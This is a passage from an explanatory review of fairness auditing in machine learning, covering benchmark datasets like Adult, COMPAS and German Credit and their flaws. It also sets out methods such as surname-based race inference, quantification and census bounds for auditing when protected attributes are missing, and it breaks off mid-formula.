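The team seems to have excluded the warfarin data because of which files it happened to find. Simson and colleagues describe four files of notes on how genes affect the drug, with no demographic details apart from a column that marks a few cases involving children. Kallus and colleagues had earlier downloaded a different file from the same database, PharmGKB, which covers 5,700 patients and includes their sex, ethnicity and age. The missing attributes could therefore be found by searching for another file, without anyone having to guess them.

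The football data is a similar case. It comes from the video game FIFA 20, covers about 20,000 players and includes their nationality. Awasthi and colleagues selected 2,883 players recorded as English or German and guessed their nationality from their names to see how well guessing works. Simson and colleagues objected that the players' nationalities were guesses, but the survey their team started from lists geography as a sensitive feature of this dataset.

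The team's other objection to the football data, that it has no obvious outcome to predict, is more convincing. Awasthi's team chose to predict whether a player's wage was above the median. Another team could choose a different outcome, and their results would not be comparable.

The diabetes data covers only women from one Native American community. Their sex and ethnicity are known, but the data can't be used for an audit by race or sex, because measuring a gap requires at least two groups. Age is the obvious attribute left to audit.

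Six of the 18 datasets, the polls and the warfarin files, were dropped only because they had no protected attributes. The polls have no people in them, and the warfarin patients' details were available elsewhere, so the filter excluded little useful data from this list. This is roughly what we would expect, because fairness researchers had already chosen to use these datasets.

### Hiring data

In a narrower field, requiring recorded attributes can leave very few datasets. In the doctoral thesis *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) examined software that lets people without technical training build prediction models. To find hiring data to test it on, Narayanan searched Google Scholar, Kaggle and several dataset repositories for openly available datasets in table form that contained both demographic variables and employment information.

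Six datasets qualified. Three are fictional or synthetic, according to their own descriptions: one on job satisfaction, one of general employee records, and one that IBM created about why employees leave. Of the other three, one covers promotions and another students' job placements. The last is the only one described as containing companies' recruitment decisions, for a little over 500 candidates at four firms. The search also found data from Pymetrics, a company that sells hiring assessments, but it was not public.

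Whoever writes a program to generate a made-up dataset can easily include a sex column. Such a dataset can be useful for checking that the software calculates a gap correctly, but it is not evidence about any employer, because the size of the gap depends on how someone generated the records. In this case the combined rules let in invented employees and kept out a company's real applicants, although people usually defend the filter on the grounds that it keeps the data in which researchers can measure real gaps.

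The public-access requirement, not the attribute filter, excluded Pymetrics. The two criteria are hard to separate in practice, because privacy concerns give a company reason to withhold the files that contain race or ethnicity.

### Conditions that come with the filter

Researchers rarely apply the attribute filter alone. The other conditions are often reasonable too, but each one removes more datasets or more detail.

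Public access is the most common condition, and it lets other researchers check the results. This condition removed 11 datasets from FairGround's starting list, more than the number that had no protected attributes. It also favours government records over company files.

Most mitigation methods in these comparisons also need an outcome with two values, such as repaid or defaulted. Other outcomes have to be split in two. Kallus and colleagues, for example, divided the right warfarin dose into low and high at 35 milligrams a week. After the split, a patient who needs 36 milligrams counts the same as one who needs 70. The audit can show that one group gets the wrong category more often, but not whether that group's doses are further off.

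Researchers often reduce the protected attribute to two groups also, because some mitigation methods accept only two. In Adult, Biswas and Rajan reduced race to white and non-white, and FairGround's default for such methods is to compare the majority with everyone else. Merging groups discards most of the information on race for which the dataset was selected, and it can hide a gap completely. Suppose a model approves 60 percent of white applicants, 45 percent of Black applicants and 75 percent of Asian applicants. If the non-white group is half Black and half Asian, its approval rate is also 60 percent, which hides the gap of 30 percentage points between Black and Asian applicants.

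A less obvious condition is that the dataset must already contain a disparity. *Navigating Ensemble Configurations for Algorithmic Fairness* (Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues, 2022) tested combinations of mitigation methods and ensembles, which are models built from several simpler ones, on 13 datasets. Some were standard in fairness research, and the team picked others from OpenML, a public repository, because they had demographic data and some existing disparate impact.

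Disparate impact is the rate of positive outcomes in the disadvantaged group divided by the rate in the advantaged group, so 1 means the rates are equal. For the bank that approved 45 percent of group B and 60 percent of group A, it is 0.75. In Feffer's datasets, it ranges from 0.26 for Titanic survival to 0.85 for a speed-dating experiment. The researchers considered results between 0.8 and 1.25 acceptable, and ten of the 13 datasets start outside that range.

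Selecting datasets for their disparities makes sense for testing how well a method closes a gap, since there has to be a gap to close. But organisations may also apply these methods as a precaution to models that are already close to parity, where the methods can do harm. Biswas and Rajan found that all three methods that adjust a model's predictions after training increased bias in the five least biased of their 40 models. Researchers who select datasets for their disparities have fewer chances to notice this harm.

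### The narrower claim

The main objection to auditing only datasets with recorded attributes is that a mitigation method that works on them may not work on the datasets left out. This objection applies even if all the measurements are correct, so that a gap in the Adult dataset is as large as researchers say and the method did reduce it.

Biswas and Rajan's results show how easily this problem can arise. They conclude that adjusting predictions after training works well for the most biased models and badly for the least biased ones. But four of their five most biased models predict survival on the Titanic in 1912, and four of the five least biased predict credit risk in German Credit, a dataset from a German bank in the 1970s. The pattern could hold for biased models in general, or it could come from differences between these two datasets. Five datasets are too few to tell.

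Supporters of the filter can reply that a narrower claim is still true. The claim "These methods reduced the gap in most of the Titanic models we tested" is correct, anyone can check it, and other researchers can add to it. Simson and colleagues take this approach when they call their results "illustrative rather than prescriptive". If no one has evidence about car loans, it is better to say so than to guess, because a regulator that knows the evidence is missing can try to collect it.

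This argument seems logically sound, but whether it works in practice depends on researchers stating the narrow claim and readers remembering it. Biswas and Rajan summarize their finding in terms of "models with more bias" and don't mention the Titanic data. A published list of exclusions like FairGround's helps because readers can see which kinds of data were left out and, as with the warfarin patients, whether they had to be.

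The reply is least satisfying for people who can't wait for better evidence. A car lender that wants to reduce unfairness has to decide which method to use, if any, and will probably rely on whatever rankings exist, even if they come from mortgage data, census surveys and shipwreck records and the researchers carefully limited their conclusions.

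## The case for a larger and more varied pool of datasets

Most published comparisons of bias mitigation methods use the same few datasets. Some researchers think this narrow choice is the real problem. They accept that audits need datasets with recorded race, sex or nationality, but argue that many more of these exist than researchers use. If they are right, the field could get better evidence about lending or medicine without guessing anyone's race.

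### Over 200 datasets and three favourites

Fabris and colleagues counted how often fairness researchers use each dataset. They searched seven major conferences and more than twenty workshops from 2014 to June 2021 for articles with words such as "fair", "bias" or "parity" in the title. After they removed articles that used the words in an unrelated sense, 558 remained. These used 226 datasets that met the team's criteria. Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. Only six other datasets appeared in ten or more articles. Over 100 appeared once, in some cases because they are not public.

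The 226 datasets cover subjects as different as Italian car insurance, kidney exchanges and poverty in Colombia. But most can't replace Adult in a benchmark comparison, because many contain images or text and some have no recorded attributes. Only the 37 that Simson and colleagues started from were tabular datasets that researchers had used for fair classification, which still leaves far more than three to choose from.

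The most popular datasets are widely used partly because researchers adopted them early. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traces Adult's use in fairness research to a 2009 study that used it partly because it recorded protected attributes. Later researchers used the same datasets so that they could compare their results with earlier ones. As Fabris and colleagues point out, a familiar dataset also reassures readers that nobody made up the data to suit the method. These are sensible reasons for any one team, but when every team follows them, the field keeps testing on the same data.

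More recent counts look similar. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 studies from searches that ended in September 2025. Adult appeared in 48, German Credit in 37, COMPAS in 30 and Bank Marketing in 27. Adult's share is about half, compared with a fifth in the earlier survey. The earlier survey included a lot of work on images and text, where nobody would use Adult, so the higher share doesn't show that Adult has become more popular.

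Fairness papers continued to rely on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit in 2026. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) uses only these three datasets, and *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds only Bank Marketing. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) includes all three among its seven datasets. In September, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) tested an auditing method on COMPAS, German Credit and a dataset of Portuguese students. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* keeps Adult and COMPAS but replaces German Credit with records of 30,000 credit customers. These papers are not a representative sample, so they can't show whether reliance on the three datasets is declining.

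### Flaws in the three datasets

Relying on the three most popular datasets matters more because they are flawed. German Credit has the most serious flaw for a fairness audit. One of its columns combines sex and marital status, and the original documentation assigned each code to a single sex. Fabris and colleagues explain that one code covers single men as well as women who are married, separated or divorced, so no one can reliably tell from the file who is a woman.

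Suppose half the people with this code are women and half are single men, and 60 percent of the women and 80 percent of the single men repay on time. An auditor who reads the code as "female" will report that 70 percent of women repay on time, which is wrong for both groups.

A corrected version has been available since 2019, but the mistake persists in papers beyond the 10 of 22 that Simson, Fabris and Kern counted. Two of the 2026 papers above, *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* and *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, also list sex as the dataset's protected attribute. *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (2026) reports a gender gap of 0.0748 in the data, although the file can't be used to measure one reliably. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* avoids the problem by using age instead, but it puts borrowers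 under 25 in the same group as those over 60.

German Credit also includes only people the bank had approved for a loan, so auditors can't use it to see whom the bank turned away. Its compilers included extra defaulters to balance defaults against repayments.

COMPAS is more recent and concerns a real decision. Its main weakness is that its outcome is rearrest, which depends on where police patrol as well as on what the defendant did. A mitigation method can therefore equalise true positive rates across groups among people whom police rearrested, but leave them unequal among people who committed another crime. Fabris and colleagues also describe clerical errors and mismatches, which arose because ProPublica had to combine records from several public offices.

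The COMPAS data has no standard cleaning procedure, so studies that use it may have covered different sets of defendants. Adult has the same problem to a lesser degree. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), which compares mitigation methods on synthetic copies of real data, reports numbers of people for both datasets that differ from those in other papers.

| Study | People in Adult | People in COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
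| *Where to Intervene?* | 47,621 | 5,050 |
| *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* | 48,842 | 5,278 |
| *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* | 45,222 | 6,172 |
| Simson and colleagues | 32,560 | 4,743, 6,172 or 11,757, depending on the version |

Some of these differences have a good explanation. For example, a study that compares only Black and white defendants will drop everyone else. But the main advantage of a common dataset is that results can be compared across studies, and they are less comparable if one team's version of COMPAS has twice as many people as another's.

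Adult comes from a careful government survey, so its protected attributes are self-reported. However, predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 has little practical use, about 7 percent of the rows have missing values, and the $50,000 threshold turned out to be a bigger problem than either.

### How Ding and colleagues rebuilt Adult

The Adult dataset records only whether each person earned more than $50,000, so Ding and colleagues needed the original incomes to find out whether the threshold mattered. Adult's documentation gave its source only as the "1994 Census database", which could have meant several things.

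The documentation of a related dataset led the team to a 1994 supplement to the Current Population Survey, a Census Bureau survey of about 60,000 households. Adult's documentation didn't link its 15 columns to any of the supplement's more than 400 variables. For each column, the team searched for candidate variables by keyword and worked out by hand how the survey's codes corresponded to Adult's. They accepted a candidate only if every row of Adult exactly matched a survey record on that variable and all the variables they had already identified.

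Thirteen of the 15 columns passed this test. Country of birth nearly passed, matching exactly in every row once the team changed Russia and Guyana to "unknown". The last column, a statistical weight that the Census Bureau calculates, had no exact match, and they left it out. Their reconstruction has 49,531 people, slightly more than Adult, and includes each person's income in dollars.

In 1994 the median income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A model that always predicted an income of $50,000 or less would therefore be right for about 89 percent of women. The team's standard model was right for 85 percent of people overall, 91.4 percent of Black people and 92.7 percent of women. Machine learning models often do worse for disadvantaged groups, but on Adult they look more accurate for women and Black people because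 so few of them earned more than $50,000.

The team then varied the threshold from $6,000 to about $70,000 and trained a new model for each value. The gaps in positive predictions and in true positive rates changed substantially. The team also tested three mitigation methods: one that altered the data before training, one that constrained the training, and one that set a different cut-off for each group afterwards. Equalising positive predictions reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. Someone who tests methods only on Adult may therefore conclude that fairness requires a smaller loss of accuracy than it would at a more typical threshold.

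The threshold also affected the conflict between fairness measures. When the team constrained training to equalise positive predictions, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the threshold changed. At high thresholds, too few people had a positive outcome for the team to compare the methods meaningfully by this measure.

### The Folktables datasets

Ding and colleagues also built replacements for Adult. They used the American Community Survey, a mandatory survey that the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. Their software package, Folktables, turns the public part of the survey into five prediction tasks. The table gives each task's size in 2018 and compares a trained model's accuracy with that of always choosing the more common answer.

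| Task | Prediction | People | Always the common answer | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance, among people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address as a year ago, among people aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | Having a job | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
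| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

Researchers can run each task on any of the 50 states or Puerto Rico, in any year from 2014 to 2018, giving 255 datasets per task. All five tasks include age, race and sex. The survey also covers disability and citizenship, which fairness studies rarely examine. Researchers can build their own tasks with the package, so they could audit by these attributes too. They can also change the income threshold. *Where to Intervene?*, for instance, sets it near the median, at about $38,000.

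Because every state's data came from the same questions, the team could test whether results depend on the state. They trained a separate model on ACSIncome for each state, then applied the three kinds of mitigation. Altering the data before training reduced the gap in positive predictions by 10 percent in some states and hardly at all in others. Adjusting the cut-offs after training lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent in some states and by nearly 5 percent in others.

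Moving a model to another state was even riskier. A model that predicted high incomes at equal rates for each racial group in the state where it was trained could fail to do so elsewhere. The team found that accuracy and the gap between groups could each rise or fall, with no reliable pattern.

Results were much steadier over time. Models trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate when tested on each year up to 2018, but the gap in positive predictions barely changed, with or without mitigation. This is mildly reassuring for people who use slightly old data, but the test covers only five years, so it does not justify using data from 1994 or the 1970s.

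Researchers can also train one model for the whole country or one for each state. With adjusted cut-offs, state models reached 80.2 percent accuracy and the national model 79.2 percent, while both nearly closed the gap between white and Black people. The higher accuracy probably has little to do with fairness methods, because state models were also about one point more accurate without them.

The gaps also persisted in a larger, more recent dataset. The team compared their rebuilt Adult with ACSIncome from 2018, which has over 30 times as many people. The gap in true positive rates between white and Black people was 11.5 percentage points in the older data and 14.8 in the newer. The comparison is imperfect because $50,000 was a much less unusual income in 2018 than in 1994, and the team had already shown that the gaps depend on how unusual the threshold income is.

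These results are a strong case against drawing general conclusions from Adult, because results differ between states even for one question in one survey. They are weaker evidence that the best method changes from state to state. Ding and colleagues conjecture that no method would beat adjusted cut-offs on any of their datasets. They reason that the underlying models are probably close to the best possible accuracy, and existing theory implies that adjusting the cut-offs is optimal for such models.

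Folktables has clear limits as a replacement. Its data cover only the United States, as its creators acknowledge. Its tasks come from census questions, and one of them is to predict whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes, which few institutions need to do. German Credit is old and badly coded, but it concerns credit decisions, which banks make every day.

### Collections of existing datasets

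Other researchers have tried to make existing datasets easier to use. *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification* (Hirzel and Feffer, 2023) presents software that fetches 20 datasets and labels each one's protected attributes and favourable outcomes. Hirzel and Feffer argued that most papers used only a handful of datasets because finding and labelling more was hard, and they hoped future papers would use at least 20.

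The 20 datasets come from only 16 sources, because COMPAS and the Portuguese student data each appear twice and a US health spending survey appears three times. At least 11 of the datasets are American, and the smallest has only 118 rows. A standard classifier reached 100 percent balanced accuracy on a couple of them, which suggests that those datasets are too easy to reveal much about the difficult cases in real decisions.

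Software that makes datasets easier to use can also spread their errors. The entry for German Credit repeats the coding mistake. It defines the privileged group by three codes that it labels as male, so anyone who accepts the default setting will run an audit by sex that the data can't support.

FairGround is the largest of these collections, with 44 entries. Simson and colleagues describe each entry with 35 annotations, such as its country and source, and 27 calculated features, such as how well the other columns predict the protected attribute. Researchers can use these descriptions to choose datasets for a stated reason rather than out of habit. FairGround's software also cleans each dataset the same way by default, which should reduce the kind of disagreement seen with COMPAS.

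A dataset that records sex, race and age produces six of FairGround's 136 scenarios, one for each attribute and one for each pair. For datasets with four or more attributes, the team used only the single attributes. The first and longest job in the full experiment ran for 11 hours on one machine with 76 processor cores, so computing time is a weak reason to use only three datasets.

### How much the collections widen coverage

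Because FairGround counts different versions of the same data separately, grouping its entries by source gives a better idea of their variety.

| Source | Entries | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Folktables | 10 | United States |
| Bank Marketing | 4 | Portugal |
| German Credit | 4 | Germany |
| COMPAS | 3 | United States |
| Health spending survey (MEPS) | 3 | United States |
| Synthetic data | 3 | None |
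| Communities and Crime | 2 | United States |
| Law school students | 2 | United States |
| Secondary school students | 2 | Portugal |
| Eleven other sources | 11 | Five from the United States, six from elsewhere |

The 44 entries come from 22 sources, 19 of which contain real data. Simson and colleagues put the American share at nearly 60 percent, based on a table that counts 47 entries. The published list of 44 has 25 American entries, or 57 percent. Even if each real source is counted only once, ten of the 19 are purely American.

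Folktables alone supplies ten entries, since each of its five tasks comes in a full and a smaller version. These tasks are useful, but their data all come from the same questionnaire in the same country. If the survey's racial categories fail to capture an important difference between groups, that difference will be missing from all ten entries.

Twelve entries come from single European countries, but eight of these are versions of just two datasets, Bank Marketing and German Credit. The other four are two files on Portuguese students, a Slovenian dataset on nursery school applications, and Dutch census data covering about 60,000 people. The Dutch data records citizenship, which makes it one of the few options for an audit by nationality. The survey by Fabris and colleagues also lists French employment data and Italian car insurance data, but neither is in FairGround. None of the single-country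 entries comes from Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

Simson's team also built smaller collections designed for variety. One, limited to one dataset per country, has ten datasets, including a synthetic one and one with participants from around the world. The team calls this more diverse than usual but still insufficient. Another contains 22 scenarios on which the mitigation methods behaved as differently as possible. Six of the 22 come from Folktables and 15 are American.

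This second collection is some evidence for keeping several tasks from one survey. Methods may behave quite differently when predicting employment than when predicting insurance coverage, even for the same population. But a researcher who wants to know whether a method works for Kenyan borrowers learns little from either task.

A study can be much larger than FairGround and still be narrower. The 120 main tasks in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* are the five Folktables predictions, repeated for each combination of three protected attributes and eight states, all with data from 2018. Of the six datasets behind its 12 additional tasks, four are American, one contains celebrity photographs, and the sixth is German Credit, which the study tests by gender as well as age.

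The larger pool of datasets has improved the evidence by letting researchers check whether a result depends on Adult's income threshold, on one American state or on a single prediction task. It has done less to add data from countries and industries where protected attributes are rarely recorded, because the additional datasets also had to include those attributes.

### Simulated and newly collected data

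Simulated data is an easy way to fill gaps in the pool of datasets. The researcher decides how much bias the data contains, so the audit's result can be compared with a known answer. *Where to Intervene?* uses a generator called BiasOnDemand to create six such datasets. However, the settings were adjusted until the fairness measures showed strong bias, so the results can't show how often real data is this biased.

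Collecting new data is slower, but it can reach people whom existing datasets leave out. A recent example is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony's research division, Sony AI, released in November 2025. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* describes more than 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 participants. Computer vision researchers have often relied on photographs taken from the internet without permission. FHIBE's participants, who came from 81 countries or regions, consented after receiving detailed information about the risks, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*.

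FHIBE covers far more countries than FairGround does, and its participants agreed to take part. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that the dataset lets researchers test differences between cameras and lighting conditions as well as between groups of people. This helps them find out whether a model fails because of who is in the picture or how it was taken.

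Building the dataset was harder than the team expected. *FHIBE*, an account of the project, reports that it took over three years and required specialists from many fields, outside data vendors and quality checkers. Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2025), a press summary in Japanese, notes that the dataset was costly to make. Sony AI paid for it, and few university groups could afford to do the same.

Even so, the dataset is too small for precise comparisons between most countries, since nearly 2,000 people from 81 places is an average of about 25 per place. Comparing groups of countries is more practical, but it may hide differences within each group.

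The approach would also be difficult to copy for lending. Researchers building an image dataset can ask volunteers for a photograph and then mark where the face is. To learn whether someone repays a loan, a lender has to grant the loan and wait, perhaps for years. The law may also prohibit the lender from asking about race. A research team could recruit volunteers willing to share their race and their loan records, but people who have defaulted, or who fear discrimination, may be the least likely to sign up.

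## The case for keeping datasets without recorded attributes

Opponents of filtering out datasets without recorded attributes argue that discrimination is most likely to go unnoticed where nobody records people's race, sex or nationality, so a researcher who drops these datasets leaves out the settings that most need an audit. With car loans, for instance, they would rather use the existing files than wait for someone to publish files that record borrowers' race, which may take a long time.

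Online ad platforms, for example, don't tell advertisers the race of the people who saw an ad, so Facebook's delivery reports would have failed the attribute filter. Researchers got around the missing data by targeting ads at people on voter lists, which record race in a few US states. They found that Facebook's delivery of job and housing ads was biased by race and gender even when the advertiser targeted all groups equally. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, recount that this work helped prompt a Justice Department lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's owner. In a 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to reduce bias in its delivery of housing, job and credit ads.

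This argument works only if auditors can learn something reliable about groups that nobody recorded. They can guess each person's group, estimate group totals, or calculate a range for the gap between groups. Developers can also train a model to perform better for whichever people it serves worst, without knowing which groups they belong to.

### Guessing race from surname and address

The best-known way to guess race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from census figures on how common a surname is in each racial group and how many members of each group live in a given area. Bayes's rule combines them:

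$$\Pr(r \mid s, g) = \frac{\Pr(r)\,\Pr(s \mid r)\,\Pr(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} \Pr(r')\,\Pr(s \mid r')\,\Pr(g \mid r')}$$

Here $r$ is the group, $s$ the surname and $g$ the location, and the sum runs over all groups.

Suppose group A makes up 80 percent of a country and group B 20 percent. A certain surname belongs to one in 1,000 members of A and four in 1,000 members of B. One in 10,000 members of A and three in 10,000 members of B live in a certain neighbourhood. For someone with this surname and address, multiplying each group's population share by its two rates gives 0.00000008 for A and 0.00000024 for B, so the person has a 75 percent chance of belonging to B. The surname alone gives a 50 percent chance, and the address alone 43 percent.

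The formula assumes that surname and location are independent within each group. That assumption fails if, for example, families from one immigrant community share a few surnames and live in the same district.

Suppose an auditor estimates that a person has a 75 percent chance of belonging to group B and a 25 percent chance of belonging to group A. The auditor can assign the person to B if 75 percent exceeds a chosen cut-off, or weight them as three quarters of a person in B and a quarter in A. Stricter cut-offs give more certain guesses but leave more people unclassified. When Chen and colleagues guessed the race of US mortgage applicants from their census tract, a cut-off of 0.5 left out 6.5 percent of applicants and a cut-off of 0.9 left out 63 percent.

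### How wrong guesses change the gap

Suppose a lender approves 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B, a gap of 0.20. An auditor guesses the group correctly for 85 people in each. If the errors have nothing to do with approval, the people guessed to be in A are 85 real members and 15 members of B, and their approval rate is

$$0.85 \times 0.50 + 0.15 \times 0.30 = 0.47.$$

The same calculation gives 0.33 for the people guessed to be in B, so the measured gap is 0.14. Random errors mix the two groups and make them look more alike. If the groups are the same size and the guesses have the same accuracy $a$ in both, the measured gap is $(2a-1)$ times the true one. An auditor who knows that $a$ is 0.85 can divide 0.14 by 0.70 and recover the true gap of 0.20.

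That correction fails when the errors are related to approval. In every row of this table, the guesser is right about 85 percent of each group.

| Members of A guessed wrongly | Members of B guessed wrongly | Rate in guessed A | Rate in guessed B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 refused | 15 approved | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated to approval | Unrelated to approval | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
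| 12 approved, 3 refused | 2 approved, 13 refused | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 15 approved | 15 refused | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 |

The same guesser can more than double the gap, hide it or reverse it, depending on whom it gets wrong.

Chen and colleagues explain why guessing people's group from their address often exaggerates gaps in lending. Members of the disadvantaged group who live in a wealthy area are more likely both to get a loan and to be assigned to the wrong group. In their examples, a wealthy neighbourhood has 70 members of A and 30 of B, and a poor one has 30 of A and 70 of B. The auditor assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood. The table adds the result of using weights instead of a cut-off, and a last row in which the lender favours A over B within each neighbourhood.

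| Whom the lender approves | True gap | Gap with a cut-off | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the wealthy area, no one in the poor area | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Wealthy area: 70% of A, 80% of B. Poor area: 20% of A, 30% of B | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Wealthy area: 80% of A, 70% of B. Poor area: 30% of A, 20% of B | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.22 |

Weights based on each area's demographic makeup accurately measure the gap in approvals between groups when a lender treats neighbours alike. But they spread each area's approvals evenly over its residents, so they miss any preference between neighbours. If the lender favours the advantaged group within an area, the weights understate the gap, and the audit misses some of the discrimination it is meant to find.

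The same team checked both approaches on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had reported their race. Cut-offs overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weights understated them. An auditor who reports both figures cannot assume that the true gap lies between them. It did in this dataset, but in the middle row of the table both figures are too high.

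### Inferred race in advertising audits

Imana and colleagues studied what happens when auditors of advertising platforms have to guess race. In the usual audit, the auditor shows two ads to the same audience at the same time and compares the racial make-up of the people who saw each. Prices and who is online affect both ads equally, so any difference in racial make-up should come from the platform's algorithm. The platform reports only totals, so the auditor can't use each viewer's probability of belonging to a given race and has to build the audience beforehand from guesses about race.

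The researchers tested how accurate the guesses would be by applying BISG to 100,000 voters in North Carolina, where voter records include race. With a cut-off of 0.5, 47 percent of the people BISG classified as Black were white. A cut-off of 0.7 reduced this to 38 percent. The opposite error was less common. At the 0.5 cut-off, 14 percent of the people BISG classified as white were Black.

The team then simulated a platform that showed one ad to Black users less often than to white users and a second ad to both at the same rate. The audience had 10,000 people, of whom about 650 saw each ad. An audit using guessed race missed a wide range of biases that an audit using true race detected. The missed biases ranged from mild, with Black users seeing the ad at about 85 percent of the rate for white users, to severe, at about 59 percent. Larger audiences and stricter cut-offs narrowed this range.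 After a correction based on the error rates from North Carolina, the audit using guessed race detected the biases it had missed.

The researchers had expected errors in guessing race to exaggerate bias in some cases and hide it in others, but they proved that in their model errors can only hide it. Chen's mortgage results differ, probably because Imana's model assumes that the platform responds to people's true race. Under that assumption, the errors within each race are unrelated to who sees the ad. If a real platform responded partly to where people live, the errors would be related to who sees the ad and could exaggerate the bias. The correction also assumes that the error rates are known exactly, and no one has yet tried it on real ads.

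### Estimating group totals

To measure a gap in approvals, an auditor doesn't need to know who belongs to group A, only how many members of A are among the approved and how many among the refused. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* applies a branch of machine learning called quantification, which estimates such shares directly. It requires a small extra dataset with recorded attributes, which a bank might get from a voluntary customer survey. Slightly simplified, the procedure is:

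1. The bank runs its lending model on the survey respondents and separates those it would approve from those it would refuse.
2. For each of these two sets, it trains an estimator that predicts the share of group A from the other columns.
3. It runs the lending model on its real applicants and separates them in the same way.
4. It uses the matching estimator to find the share of group A among the approved and among the refused.
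5. It converts these shares into approval rates.

One simple estimator guesses each person's group and then corrects the count:

$$\text{share of A} = \frac{\text{share guessed to be in A} - f}{t - f}$$

Here $t$ is the fraction of real members of A that the guesser identifies, and $f$ is the fraction of other people it wrongly puts in A. Suppose $t$ is 0.80 and $f$ is 0.10 in the survey. The bank approves 400 of 1,000 applicants. The guesser puts 110 of the approved (27.5 percent) and 270 of the refused (45 percent) in A. The formula corrects these shares to 25 percent of the approved (100 people) and 50 percent of the refused (300 people). Group A's approval rate is therefore 100 out of 400, or 0.25, and everyone else's is 300 out of 600, or 0.50. Without the correction, the bank would have measured a gap in approval rates of 0.18 instead of 0.25.

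The example uses the same error rates for approved and refused people, but the bank can measure the rates for each group separately in the survey. Errors related to approval then no longer distort the result, if the survey's error rates also hold for the real applicants.

The researchers compared six methods on Adult, COMPAS and the Taiwanese credit card data, making over 700,000 separate estimates. Their preferred method, SLD, starts with the group shares in the survey, uses them to estimate each applicant's probability of belonging to A, recalculates the shares from those probabilities, and repeats until the figures stop changing. The table shows SLD's results when the researchers changed the applicants' group make-up so that it no longer matched the survey's.

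| Dataset | Average error, counting guesses | Average error, SLD | SLD estimates within 0.1 of the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 0.382 | 0.055 | 85% |
| COMPAS (race) | 0.541 | 0.169 | 39% |
| Credit cards (sex) | 0.345 | 0.190 | 33% |

SLD is much better than counting guesses, but it is reliable only on Adult. An average error of 0.169 is larger than the 0.15 gap in the bank example at the start. But the changes were extreme, with the true gap on Adult ranging from −0.7 to 0.9, and a real bank might well see smaller changes.

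A skewed survey may be the bigger practical problem, because people who volunteer their race or sex may differ from those who don't. In one test of this, which used a different type of guesser, SLD's average error on the credit card data was 0.445, compared with 0.210 for a method that assumed the survey's shares applied to everyone.

### Bounding the gap with census data

A bank without a survey may still be able to calculate a range for the gap, as Kallus and colleagues did with mortgage data. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) links a bank's records to a census through a shared variable such as occupation.

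Suppose a bank has 50 applicants who work in offices and 50 manual workers, and it approves everyone with high savings, which is 45 of the office workers and 5 of the manual workers. Census figures imply that the office workers include 35 members of group A and 15 of group B, and that the manual workers include 15 of A and 35 of B. At most 35 of the 45 approved office workers can belong to A, so between 10 and 15 belong to B. Of the 5 approved manual workers, between 0 and 5 belong to B. The bank therefore approves 10 to 20 of the 50 applicants in B and 30 to 40 of the 50 in A, so the gap between the two groups' approval rates is between 0.20 and 0.60.

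The bank now knows that it approves group A more often, without guessing anyone's group. It could learn this because occupation predicted approval so well. If it had approved 30 office workers and 10 manual workers, the gap could have been anywhere from −0.20 to 0.80, and the bank couldn't have told which group it approved more often.

The researchers' program lists combinations of savings, occupation and ethnicity that fit both sources, calculates the gap for each, and reports the lowest and highest values. They ran it on 25,000 simulated cases, including many in which the two sources described somewhat different populations. The range contained the true gap every time, but its average width was 0.569, too wide to settle most disputes. They also averaged all the possible values to get a single estimate. This estimate was almost exactly right on average, but its errors had a standard deviation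 of 0.151, so a bank with only one case couldn't rely on it.

Some ranges are still useful. On the Adult dataset, every possible value of the disparate impact ratio was below 0.8, the level below which US employment regulators may suspect discrimination. But the program handles only three variables, each with two values. With two variables unique to each source and one in common, it would have to check $10^{36}$ combinations, so a real lender would need a more efficient method.

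### Training without group labels

Developers can also try to prevent unfairness without measuring it. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) observe that a model trained to minimise its average error can neglect a small group. If people in that group leave because the model works poorly for them, later versions have even less data about the group and may work even worse for it.

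Their solution is to give more weight to the people for whom the model does worst, whoever they are. The developer picks a threshold $\eta$ and trains the model to minimise

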